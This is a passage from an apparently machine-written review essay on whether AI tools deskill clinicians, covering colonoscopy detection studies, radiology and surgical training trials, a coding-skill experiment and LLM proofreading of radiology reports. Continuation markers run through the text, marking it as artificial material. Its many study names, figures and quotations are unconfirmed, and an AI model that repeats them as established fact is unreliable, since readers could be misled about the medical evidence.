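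Budzyń and colleagues favour the first reading and conclude from it that trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate the benefit. In most of these trials, the same doctors work with and without the software, and using it may make them worse when they work without it. In the Polish centres, a trial confined to the second period would have shown a gain of almost three percentage points from AI, although detection both with and without AI was lower than in the first period.

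To find out which reading is right, the researchers would have needed similar centres that went without AI over the same winter. Without them, any other change between autumn and winter could have affected the result. The proportion of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, and sedation became more common. Budzyń and colleagues argue that both changes should have raised the detection rate, which would make the fall more striking. They are right about men, who have more adenomas, but sedation made no significant difference in their own analysis. The patients were also slightly younger in the second period (a median of 59 years instead of 62), which should have lowered the rate. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the result, so these differences don't explain the fall. A change in the reasons for colonoscopy might explain it, but the reason is missing from the records of 37% of patients.

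The workload changed even more. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies counted, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* suggests that this may have led doctors to pay less attention to each patient. That could be true, but the count leaves out the screening colonoscopies that had taken up some of the doctors' time before the suspension, so it's unclear how much busier they were. Patients who have spent months on a waiting list may also differ from those referred urgently.

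The selection of days is less of a concern because the schedule determined when the software was on, so the endoscopists couldn't save their difficult patients for the days with AI.

The size of the fall varied a great deal between centres. The rates after installation in this table follow from the study's totals for each centre:

| Centre | Before AI | After, on days without AI | Change in points |
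|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

The two centres that started with the highest rates fell the most. The same pattern appeared among the endoscopists, where the rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be 4.5 points and would just miss statistical significance. Excluding a centre because its result was the most dramatic would be unfair, but a finding that depends so much on one clinic needs repeating elsewhere.

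Perhaps the best endoscopists lost the most, like the strongest writers in the experiment with Word and the most discriminating mammogram readers. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. A centre that has an unusually good autumn by chance will probably do worse in winter, whatever equipment it installs. A year of records from before the installation would have shown whether Centre 3 normally found adenomas in 40% of its patients.

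It is also uncertain how much the missed adenomas mattered. The endoscopists found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to turn into cancer, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). They found six cancers before the software was introduced and eight afterwards. These numbers show no sign of a harmful change, but they are too small to rule one out.

### The letters and the authors' reply

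In one of three letters the journal published about the study in December 2025, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that performance fell but object to calling it a decline in ability. They propose the term "skill reallocation" because, when a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist who relies on the boxes might take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel, including its blind spots, or to work out which polyps are dangerous. They consider this shift harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that people need when the software is absent, faulty or misleading.

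This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the Polish data contain no evidence of reallocation. To demonstrate it, a study would have to show that endoscopists had improved at something else while their unaided detection got worse.

Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried. They point out that the eye-movement experiment also found that endoscopists using AI mistook normal bowel lining for polyps more often, and they suspect that doctors end up looking for the software's marks instead of polyps. They are also concerned about sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. Budzyń and colleagues had left these out of the detection rate to match the measure used in older research on cancer risk. In their reply, they agree that the decline might be larger for serrated lesions because finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this.

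A third letter, by Kyle Lam, raised the possible effect on less experienced endoscopists, and the authors again replied that the evidence is scarce.

The reply is more cautious than some of the authors' earlier remarks. They had told a reporter that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", according to The Hospitalist. In the reply, they describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses and say that better studies must determine whether the effect is genuine. They also write, misleadingly, that performance fell after AI was withdrawn. The centres never withdrew it, and the endoscopists used it on some days throughout the second period, which matters when comparing the study with later ones.

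### Later studies of colonoscopy

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists in Norway performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers withdrew it. They measured how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

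The six experienced endoscopists found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The difference between the first and last phases was not significant (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), although this estimate doesn't adjust for differences between patients. Three of the six did worse in the last phase than in the first, and three did better. The less experienced group didn't get significantly worse either.

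This result is reassuring, but it doesn't clearly contradict the Polish one. The lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a loss of five percentage points is still possible. A count of larger polyps would also miss any decline limited to tiny ones. And the software didn't help the experienced Norwegians while they had it, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, in which case they were unlikely to come to depend on it.

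Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that the decline may be temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had time to readjust. On average, the experienced group's colonoscopies in the last phase took place about four months after those in the AI phase. A temporary decline would fit the idea that doctors get used to waiting for a prompt. It would be easiest to detect in the first few weeks after the software was removed, since an average over the whole phase could hide a brief dip.

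Interim results from a British trial support the same conclusion. *A Nationwide study of Artificial Intelligence in Adenoma Detection* (Olabintan, Marynina and colleagues, 2025) reports on 34 endoscopists at the first eight hospitals to finish. Their adenoma detection rate started at about 27%, rose significantly with AI and returned to its starting level when the hospitals switched the software off. The endoscopists seem to have neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting. About two-thirds of them were not yet experts, so the result is weaker evidence about experienced clinicians.

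A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the theory of a temporary decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its endoscopists also worked both with and without AI during the same period. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had started with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. If alternating were enough to cause a decline, it should have appeared in those rooms.

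An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes this as the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill endoscopists. It acknowledges that the study covered a single hospital and that some of the researchers had helped to develop the software. But it wrongly says that detection in the Polish study fell especially among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were highly experienced. It also gives AI too much credit for the improvement in Japan. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may get better over three years anyway. Without a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, that ordinary improvement could hide a small harmful effect.

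*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter published in February 2026, notes that endoscopists in the Japanese data found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial polyps. If so, the adenoma detection rate could rise while colonoscopy got worse at preventing cancer, which would make the rate a poor measure of skill. But a cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp, so a simpler possible explanation is that the patients in the two kinds of room differed despite the matching. In a much larger American study, cancer detection didn't differ significantly between hospitals with and without the software.

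That study had the comparison group that the Polish one lacked. The US Veterans Health Administration gave detection software to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others, as GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Doctors at the comparison facilities had no AI to become dependent on, so the software's benefit in this network can't have come from doctors getting worse at working without it.

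The American result also makes the Polish one look unusual. Across all days, with and without AI, the Polish centres' detection rate fell from 28.4% to 24.0% after they installed the software, whereas the American facilities' rate rose. The difference suggests that local circumstances, such as the suspended screening programme, account for at least part of the Polish fall. The American study doesn't rule out deskilling, because the researchers didn't know which colonoscopies involved AI and so couldn't measure how well the doctors performed without it. Its first author, Jason Dominitz, regards deskilling as an open question and compares the software to blind-spot indicators in cars, which may make drivers dependent but may also prevent accidents.

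A trial could answer the question by randomly assigning experienced endoscopists, not just patients or days, to use AI or go without it for several months. All would then work without AI, and the researchers would compare the two groups week by week.

### Other specialties, and what clinicians fear

There is very little evidence of this kind outside colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence on whether clinicians retain their skills after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. In the mammography experiments described earlier, the readers could see the software's output when they missed cancers. If the study by Taib and colleagues had included a third round without AI, it would have shown whether the effect persisted.

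So it is too early to say whether radiologists are losing their skills. Colonoscopy may not be a good guide to other specialties. An endoscopist has to find polyps in a moving picture while steering the camera and can't easily go back to a section of bowel she passed ten minutes ago, whereas a radiologist can look at a still image for as long as she likes.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Of the 124 endoscopists surveyed in the American colonoscopy study, who had used a particular AI tool, only a quarter worried about overreliance, and almost 78% liked using the software. The surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so the lower figure doesn't prove that experience with AI reassures clinicians.

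Neither figure is evidence about performance. An endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma normally gets no sign that it was there, and if it turns into cancer, years may pass before anyone finds out. Her level of worry about losing skill may therefore not match any real change in it. Tracking her detection rate without AI, over enough colonoscopies to separate a real change from chance, would show whether she is getting worse.

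If an endoscopist's true adenoma detection rate fell from 28% to 22%, she would need roughly 800 colonoscopies from before the software was introduced and another 800 from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance. The Polish study had about 42 per endoscopist before and 34 after, so it cautions against reading much into individual results.

### Skills that clinicians might safely give up

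Even a real loss of skill isn't necessarily a problem. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that the big question is whether it matters. Many technologies have made old skills obsolete without doing harm. Few doctors today could examine a patient's heart and lungs the way doctors usually did in the 18th century, because they have stethoscopes.

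This argument works well for the stethoscope because it is cheap and nearly always at hand. AI has to be similarly dependable before a clinician can safely lose the skill it replaces. Suppose software raises an endoscopist's detection rate by four percentage points when it is on, but relying on it lowers her rate by six points when it is off. On average, she gains 3.5 points if it is on for 95% of her patients, breaks even at 60%, and loses one point at 50%. In the second period of the Polish study, the software was on for 53% of the colonoscopies counted, so a centre that alternates like this could lose more from dependence than it gains from the software.

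An average can also hide which patients are harmed. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software is working again, but not one for a patient with serious bleeding.

The software also has to find everything that endoscopists used to find by their own skill. In the American study, it didn't improve the detection of serrated lesions after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. An endoscopist who stopped searching for herself might therefore find more adenomas but fewer serrated lesions, and her adenoma detection rate wouldn't show the loss.

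Ahmad also objects that AI needs human supervision for as long as it is in use. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, and its performance can change as the world does. A stethoscope doesn't get worse because a hospital starts to see different patients. If every endoscopist forgot how to find polyps unaided, nobody could tell if the software started to miss them.

It may be enough for some clinicians to keep the skill. A hospital could let most of its staff rely on the software while a few who regularly work without it recheck a sample of cases, as an auditor does for automated AI. That would be fairly easy with X-rays, because the auditor sees the same image as the first reader. But a colonoscopy recording shows only the parts of the bowel that the endoscopist exposed, so the auditor could find a polyp she had overlooked on the screen but not one hidden by a fold she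 never looked behind. Every endoscopist would still have to keep the skill of exposing the whole lining, even if she relied on the software to spot polyps.

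## Skill formation in students and trainees

The endoscopists in the Polish study had learned to find polyps long before they had AI to help them. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) may now have AI from her first week. If it does the difficult part of the work for her, she may never acquire the skill.

To learn to read chest X-rays, a trainee has to attempt a reading herself, find out whether she was right, and work out what misled her if she wasn't. She also needs many varied cases, because both pneumonia and healthy lungs look different from one patient to the next. Educators call a planned version of this "deliberate practice". *Quality of Narrative Feedback Generated by a Large Language Model*, a study of AI feedback in neurology teaching, describes it as repeated activities with specific objectives, measurable performance and effective feedback, and notes that trainees may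 struggle to get enough repetitions in the clinic.

Feedback can be scarce too. A senior radiologist may correct a resident's report hours later without telling her, or have no time to explain the correction. AI could comment on every case immediately, but it could also keep her from attempting the case herself. Whether a tool is assistive or automated only partly predicts which will happen. Automated AI takes the case away from her, but even with assistive AI, which leaves her the case, she may not make a real attempt if she sees the software's answer first.

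| Use of AI | Attempt | Feedback | Effort to correct mistakes | Varied cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers before the learner tries | Weakened | Little, because she has no answer of her own to compare | Little | Unchanged |
| Comments after she tries | Kept | Added | Kept, if she has to find the reason for her mistake | Unchanged |
| Does the case itself | Removed | Removed | Removed | Reduced |

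### The same X-ray under each use

Suppose a healthy man's chest X-ray shows a small round shadow low in his right lung. The shadow is his nipple, but it looks like a nodule.

If the AI answers first, a resident sees the image alongside a draft report of "normal". She notices a shadow, assumes the software accounted for it, and signs. The report is correct because the shadow is a nipple, but she hasn't learned to tell a nipple from a nodule. If the draft had wrongly called the shadow a nodule, she might have learned that error, which would be mis-skilling.

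If the AI comments afterwards, she first writes that there is a nodule and recommends a CT scan. The software then classes the X-ray as normal. She looks again, finds a fainter shadow at the same height on the left, and realises what both shadows are. The software gives her the right answer, which the spelling experiments suggest a learner needs, but she has to find the reason herself. This use also carries the risk that when the software is wrong, she may drop a correct reading because she trusts it more than herself.

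If the AI handles a case, it issues a normal report and the resident never sees the X-ray. The software would remove the same kind of case every day, so the effect would add up. Suppose 50 of 100 X-rays are normal and the software reports 40 of those. The resident reads the other 60, of which only ten are normal. She gets little practice with harmless shadows and becomes used to finding something wrong in five X-rays out of six. At a hospital without the software, she might then see disease in healthy people. Her teachers could prevent this by giving her normal X-rays from the archive, but somebody would have to plan it.

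### Why practice scores can mislead

Psychologists who study how people learn movements have found that constant feedback can raise performance during practice and lower it afterwards. In a typical experiment, people repeat a simple movement, such as pushing a lever to a target they can't see. One group hears how far off it was after every attempt, and another only after some. The first group tends to do well while the feedback lasts but can do worse on a later test without it. The usual explanation is that people who always hear their error use it to adjust the next attempt and don't learn to sense the error themselves.

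Most of this research used simple movements. A beginner at a complicated task, such as removing a tumour, may have too much to attend to, and so may benefit from frequent prompts. But the finding is still a good reason to distrust any study that tests trainees only while the AI is on, because good scores might come from the software rather than the trainee's own skill.

### Residents and students reading images

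Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, studied eight radiology residents in Italy who scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays from 0 to 18. Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with the AI's scores available on request, and 50 with them always in view. Agreement between the residents, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 with AI on request and 0.813 with AI always in view. Their errors also fell significantly, although five experienced radiologists had found the X-rays in the AI conditions slightly harder.

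Savardi and colleagues call this upskilling, but they never tested the residents without the AI afterwards. Eight residents who all copied the same software would agree perfectly without having learned anything. These residents did not copy it blindly, because their errors stopped growing with the AI's once its score was wrong by more than three points. Their errors did grow with the AI's when it was wrong by two to three points, so they seem to have resisted gross mistakes and followed moderate ones. Even on the gross mistakes, their average error was almost three points, above the two-point limit that experts had set as acceptable.

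The review *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* describes a 2023 French study in which eight residents read chest X-rays with AI detection software and then without it. With the software, their sensitivity rose from 43% to 53% and their specificity from 90% to 94%. Without it, their performance returned to its starting level. Eight residents are too few to rule out a small lasting gain, but most of the improvement evidently came from the software.

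The same distinction appears in *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, where 26 readers studied 3,000 cases on their own. Their unaided accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%, and with AI assistance it reached 75.8%. Of the 7.8-point difference between the first and last figures, the readers could reproduce only 3.2 points without help. It is uncertain whether studying caused even that smaller gain, because no comparison group took the test twice without studying.

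Reviews of medical education don't always distinguish how well trainees perform with AI from how much they learn. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* cites a study in which trainees reached the correct diagnosis from brain scans in 55% of cases with AI and 30% without it, and takes this as a sign of AI's educational potential. The figures show how well the trainees did with help, which is useful for patients, but not whether they learned from it.

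AI has done better as a teaching tool when researchers designed it for training and used many cases. The same review describes medical students who trained with AI on 100 hip X-rays and became significantly better at identifying fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. In another study, students trained on only 15 chest X-rays, and the AI group did no better than the control group. The review suggests that the number of cases explains part of the difference. The chest software was also less accurate, because it had to identify many kinds of finding rather than only fractures.

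A small randomised trial supports the idea that software can sometimes stand in for a teacher. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports that 12 residents were randomly assigned to learn to classify breast ultrasound images by themselves, with computer-aided diagnosis or with an expert. After training, the average score was 38 for those who studied alone, 52 for those who used the software and 54 for those taught by the expert. Residents with either kind of help scored much higher than those without, but with about four residents in each group, the trial can't show that the software was as good as the expert.

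### Medical students and language models

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 novice medical students. Some saw correct AI explanations, some saw plausible but misleading ones, and a control group saw none. The misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy. The correct ones didn't significantly improve it, although a language model's explanation might be expected to teach more than a mark on an image. The misled students' confidence also didn't reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

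This is a plausible first step towards mis-skilling. To show that mis-skilling had occurred, the researchers would have to test the students weeks later on similar patients, without showing them any explanation, and find that they still made the mistake they had read.

AI can also be used to prompt students with questions instead of giving them answers. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 44 second-year students prepared for one group discussion with a version of ChatGPT set up this way, and for another with their usual resources. They scored higher with the AI, both for preparation (10.3 out of 12, compared with 9.4) and for the discussion (14.9 out of 16, compared with 13.7). Their results on exam questions at the end of the teaching block, which matter most for learning, did not differ significantly. The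 discussions covered only Cushing disease and prostate cancer, so probably few exam questions were relevant, and the exam could have missed a small benefit.

### A trial with software engineers

The clearest experiment on AI and learning comes from programming. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other half worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

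The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the hand-coding group 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coders' score, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". The standardised difference was 0.738 (p = 0.01), so the average hand-coder did better than roughly three-quarters of the AI group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

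*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the full paper on the trial, identifies six ways the participants used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | Engineers | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
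| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven participants who asked only conceptual questions did about as well as the people without AI, so using the assistant didn't by itself hurt learning. They ran into many errors and solved them independently. Those who kept returning to the AI to fix their errors scored lowest, although they asked plenty of questions and took the longest, so time spent with the assistant didn't help.

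These groups are very small, and the engineers chose how they worked, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Anthropic acknowledges that the patterns don't establish cause. The comparison between the two main groups is more reliable because engineers were randomly assigned to work with or without the AI, and because Anthropic sells AI assistants and had no obvious reason to look for this result.

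The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Engineers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. A radiologist who checks an AI draft likewise has to notice that something is wrong and work out what. But the engineers already knew how to program and were learning one new library in half an hour, so they could make up for missed learning more easily than a resident, who learns to read images over years.

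Other trials outside medicine have found average effects in opposite directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate performance but reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.

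The two studies agree more closely on who gained and who lost. In the first, the gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations, while those who had the AI generate text lost their gains once they worked without it. In the second, the harm was mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. As with the engineers, the participants chose how to use the AI. A trial could settle whether the kind of help caused these differences by randomly giving some learners an assistant that provides only hints and others one that provides full answers.

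### AI tutors in simulated surgery

Surgical simulators offer the best medical evidence so far, because researchers can switch off the feedback and measure the learner's hand movements. In three randomised trials at McGill University in Montreal, students removed a virtual brain tumour with a suction instrument in the dominant hand while controlling bleeding with forceps in the other. An AI system scored their movements every 0.2 seconds on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). After several short practice attempts, they removed a more realistic tumour with no feedback during the task.

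The trials tested different kinds of teaching. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) used an AI tutor that commented only after each attempt. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) added spoken prompts whenever the student made an error. *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) gave a human teacher the AI's error alerts.

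| Trial | Groups | Last practice with teaching | Realistic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlollahi and colleagues, 70 students | AI comments after attempts; remote instructor; no feedback | AI 0.14, instructor −0.62, no feedback −0.56 | AI higher by 0.53 than instructor and by 0.49 than no feedback |
| Yilmaz and colleagues, 97 students | AI prompts during and after; instructor in person; scores after attempts only | AI higher by 0.33 than instructor and by 0.27 than scores only | AI −0.23, instructor −0.26, scores only −0.34 (no significant difference) |
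| Giglio and colleagues, 87 students | AI prompts; instructor reading out the AI's words; instructor using the AI's alerts but own words | Own words higher by 0.26 than AI alone | AI −0.35, AI's words −0.32, own words −0.14 (significantly higher than both) |

The AI tutor's advantage in the first trial was much smaller when surgeons rated videos of the realistic task without knowing which group each student was in. On a seven-point scale, they gave the AI group 4.63, the instructor group 4.40 and the untaught group 3.86, and none of these differences was significant. The instructors also taught over a video link, from a script, without access to the AI's measurements. An AI score may give higher marks for the kinds of movement that an AI tutor teaches, so a student can improve that score without surgeons judging them to be much better.

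In the second trial, the instructors taught in person. The AI group led the students who got only scores afterwards by 0.27 in practice, but by 0.11 on the realistic task. This is a mild version of the motor-learning pattern, since most of the benefit of constant prompts disappeared once they stopped. But the AI group never fell behind the scores-only group, and losing the prompts may not be why its lead shrank, because the realistic task was also harder. Yilmaz and colleagues think students differed more from one another on the harder task and needed more attempts at it. The surgeons rated the AI group higher than the scores-only group (4.30 to 3.47), although the two raters agreed poorly.

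Giglio and colleagues also had students attempt the practice task a sixth time, without feedback. Students whose teacher had used their own words still had a lower risk of causing bleeding and injury than the AI-only group, but the differences in overall score disappeared. The researchers attribute this to fatigue. Neither fatigue nor dependence on feedback explains why the students taught in the teacher's own words did better on the realistic task, which came later. Those students also reported more frustration than the AI-only group and found the task more mentally demanding, possibly because they were working harder to understand what their teacher told them.

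One resident taught that whole group, while two others read out the AI's words. The successful resident may simply have been a better teacher, so the trial is worth repeating with several teachers in each role.

Pooling such trials doesn't clearly show whether AI or human teaching is better. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, a meta-analysis of three trials, found no significant difference between AI coaching and human experts, but the results varied too much to establish that the two were equivalent. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a systematic review, favours AI as an aid to human teachers. It also cites a trial outside virtual reality in which students who had AI self-assessment as well as expert teaching did better in a practical exam, and those who had more AI sessions did better still.

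### What the AI tutor taught by accident

The tutor in the first trial trained students on four measures, all involving control of the non-dominant hand. An algorithm had picked these from 270 measures because they best separated experts from novices. Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, later checked how the students had done on the rest, comparing the 23 who had the tutor with the 23 who had no feedback, and both groups with 14 neurosurgeons.

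Fifty-two measurements that the tutor hadn't taught changed significantly in its students but not in the untaught students. Some changes were welcome, as the tutor's students damaged less healthy brain tissue than the untaught students and reached the surgeons' standard. But they also moved their dominant hand and removed the tumour more slowly than the untaught students, who had sped up with practice. The gap was about half of the surgeons' average speed for hand movement and about a third of their average rate for tumour removal.

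The researchers tested about 180 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so about nine would have changed by chance. Many measurements also overlap, such as the speed and acceleration of the same hand, so the 52 changes represent fewer than 52 separate effects. Still, the slowing was large and took the students further from expert technique.

Slowness may not be a bad habit. A beginner who works slowly and spares healthy tissue is safer than a fast one who doesn't, and the surgeons who watched the videos rated the tutor's students higher for economy of movement than the untaught group. The risk is that nobody corrects the slowness later. The tutor's four lessons were sound, but it gave no feedback on how fast the student removed the tumour, whereas a human teacher could tell a slow student to speed up.

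### When to introduce AI

An article in Nature Medicine by Ke and colleagues brought the worry about never-skilling to a wide medical audience in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, they acknowledge that there is no direct evidence from medical training. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* likewise calls their account a risk model and a research agenda, not a proven phenomenon.

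Trainees need some knowledge of their own before they can check an AI's output, which is one argument for holding AI back until they are competent. In the experiment with planted mammogram ratings, the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled. A trainee's AI-assisted reports may also look good enough that neither she nor her supervisor realises she isn't learning. Waiting would probably put trainees at little disadvantage, since they can learn to operate the software in weeks, compared with years for learning to read images.

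In practice, it is hard to decide when a trainee is competent enough to start using the software. There is no agreed threshold, and one for detecting broken hips wouldn't suit faint lung nodules. A hospital already using the software would have to switch it off for trainees, and their patients would lose its help unless a senior doctor or the software checked the reading afterwards. Keeping medical students away from language models would be even harder, because they can use them at home.

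One argument for introducing AI early is that it prepares trainees for the job they will eventually do. An article by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) quotes the view that knowing the most facts will matter less to future doctors than being able to challenge and override an AI's output. A resident who starts using the software on her first day has years to learn its typical mistakes. AI can also give feedback when supervisors are short of time, which is why Savardi and colleagues propose it as an extra tutor.

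Both sides of the debate over when trainees should start using AI can appeal to the need to override its mistakes, since a doctor can't override a wrong diagnosis without a better one of her own. They disagree about whether judging an AI's output is a separate skill. A trainee can safely learn the software last if judging its output is mostly a matter of reading the X-ray, but she loses something by waiting if it also depends on long familiarity with the software's mistakes. No trial described here compared trainees who started with AI at different stages.

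Much of the dispute over early AI arises because the two sides mean different uses of it. Few of the objections apply to software that comments after the trainee has committed to an answer, and few of the arguments in favour depend on the software answering first. It therefore seems better for trainees always to try each case themselves before consulting the AI than to pick a year of training when they may start using it. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, but the Italian residents said in a questionnaire that they would prefer to consult the AI after forming their own view, and none wanted to work without it.

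Exams without AI could show whether this is working. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a practice website that didn't prevent them from using AI. A pattern in the practice records that the study links to AI use was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who qualified for elite contests. The study suggests that contests without AI select for people who used AI to support their practice rather than replace it. However, the study was observational, so the best programmers might have improved anyway. In medicine, a similar exam would at least identify a resident who can only edit drafts, but it would do so late if she took it only at the end of her training.

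### From a 90-minute session to independent practice

The surgical trials by Yilmaz and colleagues and Giglio and colleagues each consisted of a single 90-minute session with no later test. Their participants were medical students, many of whom will never perform brain surgery. The longest follow-ups in the other studies lasted until an exam at the end of a teaching block, for the pathology students, and one week, in a trial outside medicine. No study followed trainees until they worked independently.

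An early advantage or disadvantage may not last. The students who learned the realistic tumour more slowly might have caught up after ten sessions, and a resident who leaned on AI in her first month might stop once a supervisor noticed. Small daily losses might just as easily add up. Neither a quiz after half an hour nor a simulated operation can distinguish these possibilities.

Hospitals could test their residents without AI every year and compare programmes that adopted it at different times, although those programmes would differ in other ways. A randomised trial would be more convincing but much slower. Radiologists train for about five years, so a trial that enrolled first-year residents now would not produce results on their independent work until the early 2030s. By then, hospitals will probably have replaced the software the residents trained with.

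## Which role fits diagnostic tools

The least automated diagnostic tools check work that a clinician has already done. A radiologist usually dictates her report, and speech recognition software turns it into text, with occasional mistakes. A language model can read the text and mark anything that looks wrong.

RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a test of this by Yifan Peng of Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and his colleagues. They looked for four kinds of error in chest X-ray reports: a wrong "no" or "not", confusion of left and right, a wrong statement about change over time, and transcription errors. Most of the training and test material was synthetic. GPT-4 wrote 828 pairs of reports, one correct and one with errors, and made faulty copies of 307 real reports.

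The team scored each model with F1, which combines the share of errors a model finds (recall) with the share of its flags that are right (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model scores 0.78 if it finds 78% of the errors and 78% of its flags are correct. Llama 3, an openly available model, scored 0.538 as released and 0.780 after extra training on these reports. GPT-4 scored 0.683.

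The team then ran GPT-4 and the retrained Llama on 55,339 real reports from their own hospital. Both models flagged the same type of error in 606 of them, or about 1.1%. Two radiologists checked 200 of the 606. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one did in 163. They disagreed on 64 reports, almost a third, although they were judging only the text.

Even by the stricter count, half the flags were correct, which is very good for an alerting tool. But nobody searched the unflagged reports for errors, so the share that the models missed is unknown. Requiring two models to agree removes false flags but also misses more errors. If each model found 70% of the errors and their misses were unrelated, both would flag only 49% of them.

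The spellchecker comparison fits this tool closely. The radiologist knows what she meant to say, so she can judge most flags in seconds. The software also shares a spellchecker's main limitation. It checks the report without the X-ray, so it can flag a report that mentions the left lung in one paragraph and the right lung in the next, but not one that names the wrong lung throughout. Radiologists might also reread their own reports less carefully once they have a proofreader, as the stronger writers in the experiment with Word seem to have done, though the test didn't measure this.

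### Comparing the report with the X-ray

The Dutch double-reading tool can catch some errors that a proofreader can't, because it analyses the image as well as the report. The hospitals confirmed 35 missed findings, equal to 0.1% of the 25,104 X-rays, but some were serious. Topff and colleagues list 25 lung nodules, six cases of pneumothorax and four of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Thirteen of the nodules measured at least a centimetre. One was in a 63-year-old woman with ovarian cancer, whose X-ray the hospital had reported as normal. A CT scan confirmed that the cancer had spread to her lung.

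The vendor's radiologist reviewed all 5,289 flags in less than five hours, or about eight minutes for each confirmed miss. Many flags came from vague wording in reports. When a radiologist writes "known extensive disease" without naming every nodule, the software treats the unnamed ones as missed. In a sample of 529 flagged reports, 18% contained such phrases.

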